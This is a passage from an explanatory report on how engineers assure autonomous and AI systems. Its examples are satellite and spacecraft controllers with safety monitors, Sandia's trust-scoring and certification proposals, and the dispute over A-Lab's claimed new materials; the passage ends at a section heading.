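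The fallback worked in a real failure, but its weakness is that both controllers rely on the same position estimate. The team suspects that the station's own motion confused that estimate during the failed docking, though the data are not enough to confirm this. A sudden error makes the robot appear far from its goal, which triggers the switch. A slow drift might not trigger it, and the ordinary controller would then hold the robot in the wrong place. DART's collision avoidance also failed because of shared navigation data, but Astrobee is small and slow, and it can usually hover safely.

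### A network that points a satellite

The University of Würzburg tested its neural network on InnoCube, a satellite launched in January 2025. InnoCube turns by speeding up or slowing down three small wheels, which makes the satellite rotate the other way. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the network, which reads 39 numbers once a second, including the satellite's orientation and wheel speeds, and sets how hard to turn each wheel.

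The final round of training alone took a billion simulated steps of one second each, or about 32 years of simulated time. The team varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 percent and added sensor noise, based on measurements of a ground copy in a vacuum chamber. The network did not learn further in orbit.

The real satellite differed from the simulation in ways the training had not covered. The wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, or stuck near zero speed. Their measured speed could also jump when the real speed had not changed. The network still turned the satellite to its target, but more slowly than in simulation. In one series of seven turns, the satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to settle within 1 degree of the target, compared with 14 to 38 seconds when the team simulated the same turns.

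The first test, on 30 October 2025, took place during a single pass over the ground station. The network took 114 seconds to reach the target and then held it for more than four and a half minutes. In December, the satellite could run a list of commands without live supervision, but the team limited each run to 15 minutes for safety and to save power. The main results come from 13 turns across two of these runs. The network settled within 1 degree of the target on every turn. In similar series of turns, InnoCube's conventional controller settled within 1 degree on only five of 13, and within 2 degrees on all of them.

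Engineers had tuned the conventional controller by hand before launch, for a mission whose strictest requirement was to point within 17 degrees, while the network was trained specifically to reach 1 degree. The result therefore does not show that neural networks control satellites better. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge this and present the conventional controller only as a reference. The conventional controller also moved the satellite more smoothly than the network did.

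The satellite measured these errors with the same gyroscopes that the controllers used. Small gyroscope errors build up over time, as they do on a Mars lander. A leftover error of 0.01 degrees a second would make the estimated orientation wrong by

0.01 × 120 = 1.2 degrees

after two minutes, and the data would not show it. The results therefore show how well the network followed its own estimate of orientation, but not exactly where the satellite was pointing. This should matter less for the comparison, since both controllers used the same gyroscopes.

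### Limits that hold whatever the network does

The Würzburg team surrounded the network with what it calls a Safety Cage, which caps the speed of each wheel and how quickly that speed can change. A separate monitor turns the network off if the satellite breaks a limit, such as rotating faster than 20 degrees a second, which could strain its antennas. InnoCube then tumbles freely until operators reset it. Tumbling is a safe state because the solar panels on all four of the satellite's long sides still produce enough power.

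The cap on wheel speed limits the harm from any command. About its long axis, the satellite is roughly 173 times as hard to turn as one of its wheels. A wheel at 500 revolutions per minute turns 3,000 degrees a second. If both start at rest, the satellite can then turn at no more than about

3,000/173 ≈ 17 degrees per second,

which is below the limit even if the network makes the worst possible choice. The team later raised the cap for this wheel to 700 revolutions per minute, which allows about 24 degrees a second. From then on, safety about this axis also depended on the monitor. No experiment triggered the cage, so unlike Astrobee's fallback, it has not had to deal with a real failure in orbit.

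### Learning with the monitor switched on

Run-time assurance is a stronger safeguard, in which a monitor corrects a dangerous command before the spacecraft carries it out. AFRL has studied it in spacecraft simulations. For one study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers on three tasks, with different kinds of monitor and different penalties. They then tested each controller with the monitor on and off.

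In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The monitor enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer. These are the average success rates for one training method and one kind of monitor:

| Task | Penalty in training when the monitor stepped in | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
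|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The controllers in the first row had learned to rely on the monitor, which is also a risk for the X-62A's software. Penalising controllers each time the monitor intervened reduced this reliance in two dimensions and apparently removed it in three. The reliance did not always develop, and it varied between controllers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, controllers did as well with the monitor off as with it on. The most reliable approach was to train without a monitor and penalise unsafe behaviour, which is practical in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

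Dependence may seem harmless if the monitor is always on during flight. Suppose that the monitor fails on one approach in 100. The controllers in the first row would then succeed on

0.99 × 0.92 + 0.01 × 0.34 ≈ 0.91

of approaches, almost as many as with a perfect monitor. But when the monitor did fail, about two approaches in three would fail too, so the controller would provide very little backup. Engineers who want to fly a monitor in shadow mode, as AFRL has done, should also avoid a controller that trained with the monitor's help.

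The study also illustrates the gap between verification and validation. At 20 metres, the monitor's speed limit is about 0.24 metres per second, but the task counts anything above 0.2 as a crash, so a spacecraft could stay within that limit and still be counted as crashing.

Later work focused on enforcing many limits at once. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to fly around and inspect another spacecraft while a monitor enforced limits on position, speed, orientation, temperature and power. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) report that AFRL's system handled 14 limits by January 2025. An operator could choose among several trained networks, adjust the limits and override the network with scripted commands.

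Research in 2026 moved on to harder manoeuvres. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) trains a network to imitate a conventional controller that plans ahead, and reports that the system ran in real time on commercial hardware. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026) simulated a spacecraft grasping a tumbling target with a robotic arm. Their system has separate safety filters for the spacecraft's position, its orientation and its arm. Moving one part disturbs the others, so each filter accounts for the commands that earlier filters have corrected. The system worked safely in Monte Carlo simulations at various tumbling speeds, but a simulator can easily leave something out, as happened with InnoCube's wheels.

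### A mistake that costs a picture

JPL avoided most of these problems by having its software make a decision that could not endanger the satellite. In July 2025, it tested the software, called Dynamic Targeting, on a briefcase-sized satellite built and operated by the British company Open Cosmos. Clouds block the view of Earth-observing satellites up to two-thirds of the time. NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth Observing Satellites Smarter* explains that the satellite looks about 500 kilometres ahead to check for clouds. It takes a picture when it arrives overhead if the view is clear, and otherwise cancels the picture to save storage space.

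The satellite covers about 7.5 kilometres of ground a second, so it reaches the scene in just over a minute. The Next Web's *A satellite just used AI to make its own decisions in space* (2025) reports that the whole process took less than 90 seconds, without human input. Ubotica, which made the satellite's AI processor, says in *From Passive Observation to Live Earth Intelligence* that analysing the forward view takes less than 5 seconds.

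Even fairly inaccurate software could be useful here. Suppose that 200 of 300 scenes are cloudy and that the software misjudges one scene in ten. It photographs 90 of the 100 clear scenes, missing ten, and 20 of the cloudy ones. About 82 percent of its pictures are therefore usable, compared with 33 percent for a satellite that photographs everything. JPL plans to look for fires and other rare events later. Missing one of those would matter more, but it still would not harm the satellite.

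### What a few minutes in orbit can establish

Short flights readily reveal differences that appear every time. InnoCube's network took longer to settle than in simulation on almost every turn, so the team didn't need hundreds of turns to notice. Stanford could measure its speed-up with only 18 trajectories because it solved the same problems both ways. The flights also showed whether a network would fit on an old or slow computer and run fast enough; InnoCube's needed 38 milliseconds of each second.

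These results are much weaker evidence about rare failures. NRL had one failure in eight manoeuvres, which is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 47 percent. For Würzburg's 13 successful turns, the limit is about 21 percent, by the same calculation as for Falcon 9's 13 flights in shadow mode. Both figures apply only to a network working under close limits, and on Astrobee a person also decided whether to try again after the failure. AstroForge, which plans to send its spacecraft no commands, would need far more evidence.

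Short runs also miss problems that build up slowly. InnoCube takes about 95 minutes to circle the Earth, so a 15-minute run covers less than a sixth of an orbit and only some of its changes in temperature and sunlight. Small magnetic forces keep pushing on the satellite, and its wheels have to spin faster and faster to resist them. The team had trained a second network to slow the wheels using magnetic coils, but that takes more than half an hour. The team left this network out of the flights and plans to test it in longer runs.

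## Sandia's tests of trust for high-consequence systems

Sandia National Laboratories develops the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons and also works on satellites, hypersonic vehicles and critical infrastructure. A faulty weapon controller could kill many people, so Sandia has looked for better ways to judge whether a digital controller or an AI model can be trusted. Its researchers have sped up some checks of digital controllers, published a scoring scheme for AI systems, and proposed a way to certify AI that acts in the physical world. As far as public documents show, nobody has yet used either AI scheme to certify a fielded system.

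*Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems Mission Campaign* (Leger and Zortman, 2024) defines a high-consequence system as one whose failure to function could have unacceptable results, such as extensive loss of life. A nuclear weapon has to work whenever the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. Engineers call these "always/never" requirements, and Sandia National Laboratories (2016) proposed using formal methods to show that digital controls meet them.

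### Why commercial practice is not enough

Sandia usually has few examples of the events it cares about most, whereas a company that recommends films can learn from millions of clicks and correct a mistake the next day. By the 3/n bound, showing that a safety device fails in fewer than one accident in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and each trial might destroy the device.

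In *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, Acquesta (2024) lists other ways Sandia's situation differs from industry's. Sandia's data are often incomplete, decisions may be urgent, and an adversary may try to fool the system. Sandia also needs predictions for conditions its data don't cover.

A simple example shows why such predictions are risky. Suppose that measurements at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 give y = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The formula y = x fits them perfectly, but so does

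y = x + 0.1x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

Between x = 0 and x = 3, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.1, so noisy measurements might not distinguish them. At x = 6, the first gives 6 and the second gives 42. More data from between 0 and 3 would not help much, and engineers would need to know something about the physics to choose between the formulas.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Sophisticated autonomy operations in high consequence, adversarial environments* adds that commercial machines are rarely used where someone is trying to stop them. They can also usually rely on GPS and a network connection, which a military vehicle may lose.

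### Autonomy for hypersonic flight

Sandia National Laboratories spent about seven years and $40 million on the Autonomy for Hypersonics research campaign, which ended in 2024 according to Mönch's *Catch me if you can?*, a trade press article. Hypersonic weapons fly at a mile per second or faster. A test launch takes weeks to plan. Developers hoped AI could cut planning to minutes for weapons in service, according to the laboratories' *Sandia to lead academic coalition to develop autonomy for aerospace*.

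The campaign also aimed to make the vehicles more adaptable. Sandia National Laboratories' *A4H Abstract* calls existing hypersonic systems already autonomous, but describes future ones that would sense their surroundings and choose a course of action in flight. If such a weapon also chose its own targets, it would fall under Directive 3000.09.

Flight data are scarce, so the researchers wanted to train software on synthetic data. Sandia National Laboratories' *Autonomy for Hypersonics Mission Campaign* lists a need for mathematics and tools to show that such data produce robust and secure algorithms. This is hard because a simulator can leave out whatever its developers did not know about, as DART's simulation did when it modeled a perfect receiver. The public documents mostly describe aims and research problems, so they give little basis for judging how well any learned guidance works.

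Sandia National Laboratories' *FY25 LDRD Annual Report* (2026), which covers the laboratory's internal research fund, describes a related navigation method. Sensors measure how turbulent air makes a vehicle's surface vibrate, and software uses the vibrations and the strain from air pressure to estimate speed, altitude and orientation without GPS. A method like this could also give a safety monitor what DART lacked, a source of data separate from the main navigation system.

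### Checking digital controllers

Sandia's Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems campaign is a seven-year, $45 million programme on embedded controllers, the small computers that read sensors and operate equipment inside a larger system. The campaign is not specifically about AI, and many of these controllers follow fairly simple fixed rules. But a learned controller's monitor and backup are usually conventional software, so better ways to check such software would also help assure systems that use learned controllers.

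Digital parts are hard to test because a tiny change can produce a completely different result. A spring that holds 10 kilograms and 20 kilograms will almost certainly hold 15, but adding one to a common type of 16-bit counter at its maximum of 32,767 changes it to −32,768. Digital parts also have far too many possible states to test. 33 bytes of memory can hold about as many different patterns as there are atoms in the observable universe.

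Sandia National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) divides most of the research into three areas:

| Area | Main question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable analysis | How can engineers check larger systems faster? | Showing that a finished chip matches its design |
| Impact analysis amid uncertainty | Which faults and attacks matter most when information is incomplete? | Tracing the effect of a short delay combined with a memory error from radiation |
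| Integration with systems engineering | How should managers weigh digital risk against other goals? | Comparing a safer design with a lighter or cheaper one |

The researchers consider both accidents and attacks. For attacks, they assume the adversary has a nation's resources and one insider, which can be a person or a corrupted tool. For example, a corrupted compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chip, could add a hidden function that shuts the controller down when it receives a particular 32-bit number chosen by the adversary. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so a million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the right one.

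Sandia measures progress with assurance cases, structured arguments that link each claim about a system to its evidence. In one exercise, a team has two weeks to update an assurance case after a surprise, such as a failed test. In another, it has six months to build a new controller that meets changed requirements. In a third, it tries to build a completely secure controller at any cost, which Sandia assumes is impossible. Testers may also use hidden controllers, so researchers cannot tailor their tools to the known ones. The two-week exercise seems especially relevant to autonomous systems like the X-62A, whose software changes often.

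### Results so far

The clearest published result comes from a project on combining proofs. Its researchers developed ways to ensure that properties proven for separate components still hold when engineers combine them. With these methods, an analysis of one system finished in a minute, whereas it had previously run out of memory after eight hours.

Two components with a million states each can have a trillion combined states, but engineers who check the components separately, as Gateway's contracts were meant to allow, need to examine only two million. The improvement of at least 480 times is well above the campaign's hundredfold target, but it comes from a single system that Sandia National Laboratories did not name.

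Most of the other projects develop tools. One team maps the routes by which an attack on a component could disable a whole system and looks for fixes that block several routes at once. Another estimates which chains of attack are likely and ranks the fixes. A third uses large language models to build models of a system more quickly. Several teams work on the same satellite component, a device for identifying and locating spacecraft. The annual report gives no figures for how many real faults these tools have found or missed. This gap matters most for the language models, because any connection they leave out of a system model would also be missing from every later analysis.

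### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

Sandia already had a scale, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, for judging computer simulations of physical processes. A team at level 0 relies on judgement and does not address uncertainty, while a team at level 3 treats uncertainty comprehensively and has independent reviewers check the work. The required level rises with the consequences of the decision and how much the decision depends on the simulation.

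Acquesta explains that some of these checks do not transfer easily to machine learning. Engineers normally verify a simulation by checking that it solves its equations correctly, but a learned model does not start from equations. Measuring the model's uncertainty is useful but does not show whether the code has bugs or whether the team is solving the right problem.

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) propose a scale for rating the trustworthiness of AI systems in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*. They distinguish trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, from trust, which is a person's willingness to use its results. The scale is meant to help people trust a system as much as it deserves, but no more.

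An expert first identifies the user, the user's job, and the target task that the AI will do as part of it. The expert then scores the system from 1 to 4 on five dimensions. Level 1 means that nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that helps users decide how far to trust the system. The main requirements for the higher levels are:

| Dimension | Level 2 (basic) | Level 3 (systematic) | Level 4 (comprehensive) |
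|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | Known results on a similar task | Systematic tests on the target task, with some measure of uncertainty | Known sources of uncertainty, and tests of how well users do their own job with the system |
| Bias and robustness | Major possible biases identified, and at least one measurement each of bias and robustness | Several measurements on the target task, and advice on when to use the system | Measurements of all known relevant problems, with the error each bias causes |
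| Transparency | Users roughly understand how the system reaches an answer | Users have an approximate but faithful understanding | Users have an accurate understanding and know the reasons for its outputs |
| Safety and security | Basic safeguards that users cannot verify | Tested safeguards, known sources of training data, and inputs that only trusted parties can see | Safeguards that stop even sophisticated misuse, and trusted parties who manage all known threats |
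| Usability | A basic interface, with training or documentation | Formal usability tests and full training | An interface tailored to each user |

A system receives a level only if it meets every requirement for that level. If it meets all but one of the requirements for level 3, it stays at level 2.

### ChatGPT and PhaseNet

Steinmetz and colleagues tried the model on two systems. The first was ChatGPT running GPT-4, as an aid to an analyst who checks whether reports are consistent with nuclear nonproliferation agreements. Its target task was answering questions about nuclear science.

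The second was a group of PhaseNet neural networks, which find when earthquake waves arrive in a seismometer's recording. This is the first step in detecting an earthquake or an underground explosion. The networks were trained on Italian data, and their target task was to analyse Italian recordings offline.

| Dimension | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | PhaseNet group |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
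| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT did well on general science questions, but Steinmetz and colleagues had no systematic results for nuclear science. They cite one public set of only 100 nuclear questions. Even if a model answered all of them correctly, the 3/n bound would allow an error rate of about 3 percent on similar questions. ChatGPT's performance score of 2 therefore reflects a lack of suitable tests rather than a measured error rate in nuclear science.

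PhaseNet scored 3 because its developers had tested it on the right kind of data and estimated the uncertainty by comparing several networks. It found about 80 percent of the wave arrivals, give or take 5 percentage points. It scored only 1 for bias and robustness because researchers had measured some of its biases but not its robustness.

Finding 80 percent of arrivals could be good enough for some jobs. If an analyst needs arrivals from at least three of five stations to locate an event, and each station independently has an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the analyst can locate about 94 percent of events. But a weak event is harder for every station to detect, so the misses are probably not independent, which is a good reason for level 4 to require tests of the user's whole job.

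Both systems are now old. PhaseNet's basic design dates from 2018 and GPT-4 from 2023. A newer chatbot might answer many more questions correctly, but it would still score 1 for transparency if its developer kept the weights private.

### What the scores can hide

A high score for performance characterisation does not mean that a system performs well. A model that engineers have studied thoroughly and know to be wrong half the time could still score 4. Steinmetz and colleagues point this out and suggest presenting the scores alongside information about performance. That should prevent most misunderstandings, as long as people who pass on the scores include that information.

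Steinmetz and colleagues score each dimension separately and never combine the scores, so an average can't hide a serious weakness. A system with four scores of 4 and a 1 for safety and security would average 3.4, higher than a system with five scores of 3. However, safety and security share a dimension, so a system with no protection against misuse and one with no protection against hackers could both score 1, although they need very different fixes.

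The scoring is also flexible, because a student and a weapons inspector need different amounts of evidence. Users may decide that some requirements are vital and others irrelevant, but a team that fails a requirement could be tempted to call it irrelevant. Teams could reduce this risk by choosing the requirements in advance and having someone independent do the scoring.

Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are partly subjective. For example, they base ChatGPT's bias and robustness score partly on its place in a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. Another expert could reasonably reject that evidence, since people may prefer a biased answer. The paper does not report how closely independent scorers agree.

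It also does not test whether seeing the scores leads people to trust a system more appropriately. A separate Sandia experiment suggests that appropriate trust can be difficult to achieve. Participants used an algorithm to analyse seismic data, and those who were able to change its settings often adjusted it to match their own wrong assumptions, then trusted it highly because it agreed with them. An adjustable interface might therefore earn a better usability score while making decisions worse. The level 4 test of users' performance could catch this, but many systems will never reach that level.

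### A proposal for certifying physical AI

*Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2025; published online January 2026) proposes using maturity levels to certify AI systems with a physical presence, such as drones and autonomous vehicles.

They start with seven characteristics of trustworthy AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including safety, reliability and privacy. They would assess each one at six stages, from writing requirements to monitoring the system in use. That makes 42 separate assessments. Each characteristic would have its own levels, and each level would specify the evidence it requires. They give robustness as an example:

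1. Engineers try a few scenarios and make informal claims.
2. They document tests that cover the expected operating conditions.
3. They use measurements to choose further tests and put numerical bounds on performance.
4. They establish statistical guarantees across the operating conditions and monitor the system in use.
5. They prove properties of the components that together guarantee properties of the whole system, including its response to violations.

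Software that recognises objects may be unable to reach Level 5, because nobody has a complete mathematical definition of what a drone looks like in a picture. Engineers could more easily prove that the system alerts a person whenever its measured uncertainty exceeds a limit.

### Measuring a drone detector's uncertainty

Darling and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a system that detects drones in camera images. They generate synthetic images with different aircraft, weather and backgrounds, and measure how much several neural networks disagree about each one. They then make more images like those that caused the most disagreement, retrain the networks and measure again.

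They found that the detector was more likely to be wrong when its uncertainty was high, but they give no figures for the strength of this relationship. Their only numerical limit is an example requirement that uncertainty stay below 0.3 in specified weather. They do not say which measure of uncertainty this limit uses, although the choice of measure can change the result.

Suppose that five networks give the probability of a drone as 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. The average is 0.90. The standard deviation, which measures how far the networks disagree, is about 0.03, well below the limit. Entropy, another measure that Darling and colleagues list, is

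−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47,

which is above it. The same detector looking at the same image passes by one measure and fails by the other.

Another of their suggestions, conformal prediction, gives a list of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. To get a rate of 90 percent, an engineer could take 999 test images with known labels and calculate, for each, 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. The engineer then uses the 900th-lowest value as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.65, the detector lists every label with a probability of at least 0.35. An image rated 55 percent drone, 40 percent bird and 5 percent aeroplane gets the list "drone, bird", and the system can refer it to a person.

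The 90 percent is an average over all images. If nine-tenths of the images come from daytime and the lists are right for 95 percent of those, the lists could be right for only 45 percent of images taken at dusk:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

The guarantee also requires new images to resemble the test images statistically. That condition can fail if an adversary paints a drone unusually or the system encounters a new kind of terrain. Sandia most needs reliable predictions in these situations. Under Level 4, engineers are meant to validate the guarantee across the operating conditions. This should reveal the problem at dusk if they check dusk separately, but they cannot check conditions they have not thought of.

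Disagreement between networks has a similar weakness, because networks that learned from the same synthetic images may all make the same mistake with confidence. The method would then not generate more of the images they all get wrong. Retraining could also make the networks agree more without making them more accurate. Certifiers would therefore need real images that the developers had not used.

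### Choosing between missed drones and false alarms

A more sensitive detector misses fewer drones but usually raises more false alarms. Darling and colleagues want to make such trade-offs explicit through multi-objective optimisation, which looks for designs where any improvement on one goal would worsen another.

In an invented example, setting A detects 99 percent of drones and gives ten false alarms a day, setting B detects 95 percent with one false alarm, and setting C detects 94 percent with two. The method rules out C because B detects more drones with fewer false alarms. It cannot rank A against B unless someone decides how many more false alarms are acceptable to catch one more drone.

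The answer also depends on the guards, who may ignore real alarms if they tire of false ones, much as pilots may switch off Auto GCAS if it pulls up too early. Setting A could then stop fewer drones than setting B, even though it detects more. Darling and colleagues recognise that false alarms make operators less attentive, but do not settle how certifiers should represent this effect mathematically.

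They also leave open where to set uncertainty limits, how much testing is enough, and whether level 3 means the same for one characteristic as for another. They worry that teams could meet the criteria on paper without improving the system. Their paper is best read as a research agenda, because nobody could use it to certify a drone detector until at least the first two questions have been answered.

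### Where the laboratories use AI now

According to INCOSE's *A Systems Perspective on Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Sandia was still developing its certification process in July 2025, when the head of its Trusted AI programme gave a talk on the work and the remaining research gaps.

The weapons laboratories are introducing AI in jobs where people can check the results. D2P Magazine's *AI's Eyes to Help with Component Inspections* describes Sandia software that will highlight possible defects in pictures of components for human inspectors. Fully training an inspector on manual microscopes currently takes one to two years. Highlighting can save effort, but inspectors who look only at the highlighted areas will miss any defect the software fails to highlight. Sandia could measure how often this happens by mixing in parts with known defects that the software does not highlight.

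The laboratories also used AI in developing a test vehicle called Aires Tide. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that scientists dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful tests in Utah in May 2026. A flight test can expose a flaw in the vehicle whether a person or an AI introduced it, so engineers do not have to rely only on trust in the AI.

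## Robotic laboratories that choose their own experiments

Several of the Department of Energy's laboratories let software choose experiments as well as run them. In an autonomous laboratory, software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software interprets the measurement and picks the next one. People work close to the machines and can usually stop them, but they may miss an error because results come faster than anyone checks them.

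The robots in such a laboratory must not injure anyone or start a fire, and the laboratory's conclusions must be true. Showing that a laboratory meets one of these requirements does little to show that it meets the other. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. According to a 2026 correction, the number was 36, and "new" had meant new to the software, not necessarily to science.

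### How A-Lab chose what to make

A-Lab makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, explain how they chose its targets. They searched the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, for compounds that should be stable but were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a large catalogue of known crystals. They ruled out radioactive elements, mercury, arsenic, many rare metals, and anything likely to react with air. From the rest, they chose 58 with readily available ingredients.

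People set A-Lab's goals, and the software chose how to reach them. One machine-learning model compared each target material with those in about 33,000 published procedures and suggested ingredients that had worked for similar materials. Another predicted the heating temperature. If none of these recipes produced a powder that was more than half target material, a third program designed new ones from A-Lab's record of which compounds had formed as the ingredients reacted.

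For example, one target was a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. Some recipes first formed two intermediate compounds so stable that only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt of energy per atom remained to drive the last step. The program found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70 percent.

Robot arms moved the samples between three stations, which mixed the powders, heated them in batches of up to eight, and ground and measured the products. A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and only 30 percent produced their target.

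### Identifying a crystal from its X-ray pattern

A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal form evenly spaced layers, which reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles. Bragg's law gives the first of these angles for each set of layers:

λ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance after which the layers repeat, and θ is the angle between the X-rays and the layers. The resulting peaks work somewhat like a fingerprint. However, a powder is often a mixture whose peaks overlap, and two different crystals can have almost the same pattern.

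A neural network first analysed each diffraction pattern 100 times, each time with half of some of its connections switched off at random. Its most frequent answer became the initial identification, and the share of runs that gave that answer was the measure of confidence. All 100 runs used the same network and training data, so they could agree on a wrong answer. A second program then used Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matched the measured one.

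### Known materials counted as new

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media soon after A-Lab's results appeared. According to Chemistry World, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him about a fuller study. Their contact led to *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which covers the original 41 products and two more that succeeded after people intervened, and concludes that none of the 43 was new.

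Seven of the 43 were partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product. Among the other 36, Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35:

| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern so badly that it proves nothing | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| The prediction is an ordered version of a known disordered material, with no evidence of the order | 24 |
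| The material is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The third error was the most common. In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same positions at random, whereas in an ordered crystal each element has its own fixed positions. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because standard calculations cannot represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. A search for compounds missing from the ICSD can therefore return an ordered version of a disordered compound that chemists have known for decades.

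One target, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how to tell the two apart. If the nickel atoms have fixed positions, a layer containing nickel alternates with one that has none, and the pattern repeats every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the usual copper X-ray source, λ is 1.54 ångströms, so

sin θ = 1.54/(2 × 4.20) ≈ 0.183, and θ ≈ 10.6°.

Instruments record twice this angle, so the ordered crystal should have a peak at about 21.1°. If the nickel is spread at random, every layer is the same on average, so the repeat distance is halved and this peak disappears. A-Lab's sample did not have this peak.

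Its composition was right, though. Pure magnesium oxide repeats every 4.214 ångströms and pure nickel oxide every 4.172. The sample's value was 4.203, and in a random mixture the distance changes roughly in proportion to the amount of nickel. The nickel share was therefore about

(4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

close to the quarter that the recipe called for. The process had made a well-known mixture in the intended proportions. (This was one of the two products that needed human help, as people had reground the powder and heated it again.)

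Five other products were compounds of lead and antimony, and one of them also contained tin. X-rays can barely distinguish a crystal in which tin and antimony are ordered from one in which they are mixed, because X-rays scatter from electrons and a tin atom has 50 while an antimony atom has 51. Leeman and colleagues found that known disordered compounds explained all five products.

Leeman and colleagues read their data off the published graphs, so it was of lower quality than the original data, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. Their broader point does not depend on those fits. A-Lab looked for evidence that its target was present, but anyone claiming a new material must also rule out known materials that could explain the same pattern.

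### What the correction changed

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's two leaders, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also conceded a person could do a better refinement on these samples.

*Nature* published a correction in 2026, more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data. They also reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand and found four inconclusive, leaving 36 successes from 57 targets. Outside reviewers assessed the reanalysis. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

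The two sides' numbers overstate their disagreement about the powders because they define success differently. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it forms either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. The magnesium-nickel mixture is a success by that rule, but a known material by the rule that Leeman and colleagues use. The two sides still disagree about some of the fits. Szymanski and colleagues report that in all 36 cases, a satisfactory fit requires the target, and their new manual analysis is better evidence than the automated analysis it replaced.

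A-Lab mostly passed verification because it usually produced a powder that matched its target by the project's own definition. That definition did not require a material nobody had made before, so A-Lab failed validation as a system for discovering materials. A review, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), similarly finds that the evidence supports automated synthesis guided by X-rays, and it limits the claims of novelty to the platform rather than the materials.

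The problem also arises without robots. In 2025, a team introduced MatterGen, an AI model that proposes crystal structures, and made one of its predicted compounds. Other chemists found that this, too, was a known disordered material that the model had predicted as a new ordered one. A novelty check that recognised disordered versions could have prevented either mistake, whereas better robots would not have.

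Some autonomous laboratories have an easier task because they can measure the property they are meant to improve. Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules, carried out 3,648 syntheses of tiny light-emitting crystals in search of brighter ones with purer colours. Its instruments measure the light directly, so its main result doesn't depend on identifying which of several similar crystals it has made. A badly calibrated sensor could still make those measurements wrong.

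### More results than people can check

A-Lab reported that about 30 percent of its 353 recipes produced a target, or roughly six claimed successes a day. If a specialist needs three hours to compare one pattern with every plausible known material, checking those claims would take 18 hours a day, or more than two people working full time. Checking all 21 daily results would take about eight people.

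A laboratory doesn't have to check everything to discover a common error. If Leeman and colleagues are right that two-thirds of the claimed successes were known disordered materials, the chance that three random checks would all miss the problem is

(1/3)³ ≈ 0.04.

If only one claim in ten were wrong, it would take 29 random checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding an error. These checks could fit into a 17-day run. They would work only if the specialists considered disordered materials, since a person who repeated the software's comparison would probably repeat its mistake.

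Errors can also affect which experiments the laboratory runs next. A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds and used them to predict the results of recipes it had not tried. For some targets, this ruled out up to 80 percent of the possible recipes. A wrong identification in the record could rule out a good recipe, and people reviewing the results would not see a failure because the recipe was never tested.

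### Interlocks, plan checks and people nearby

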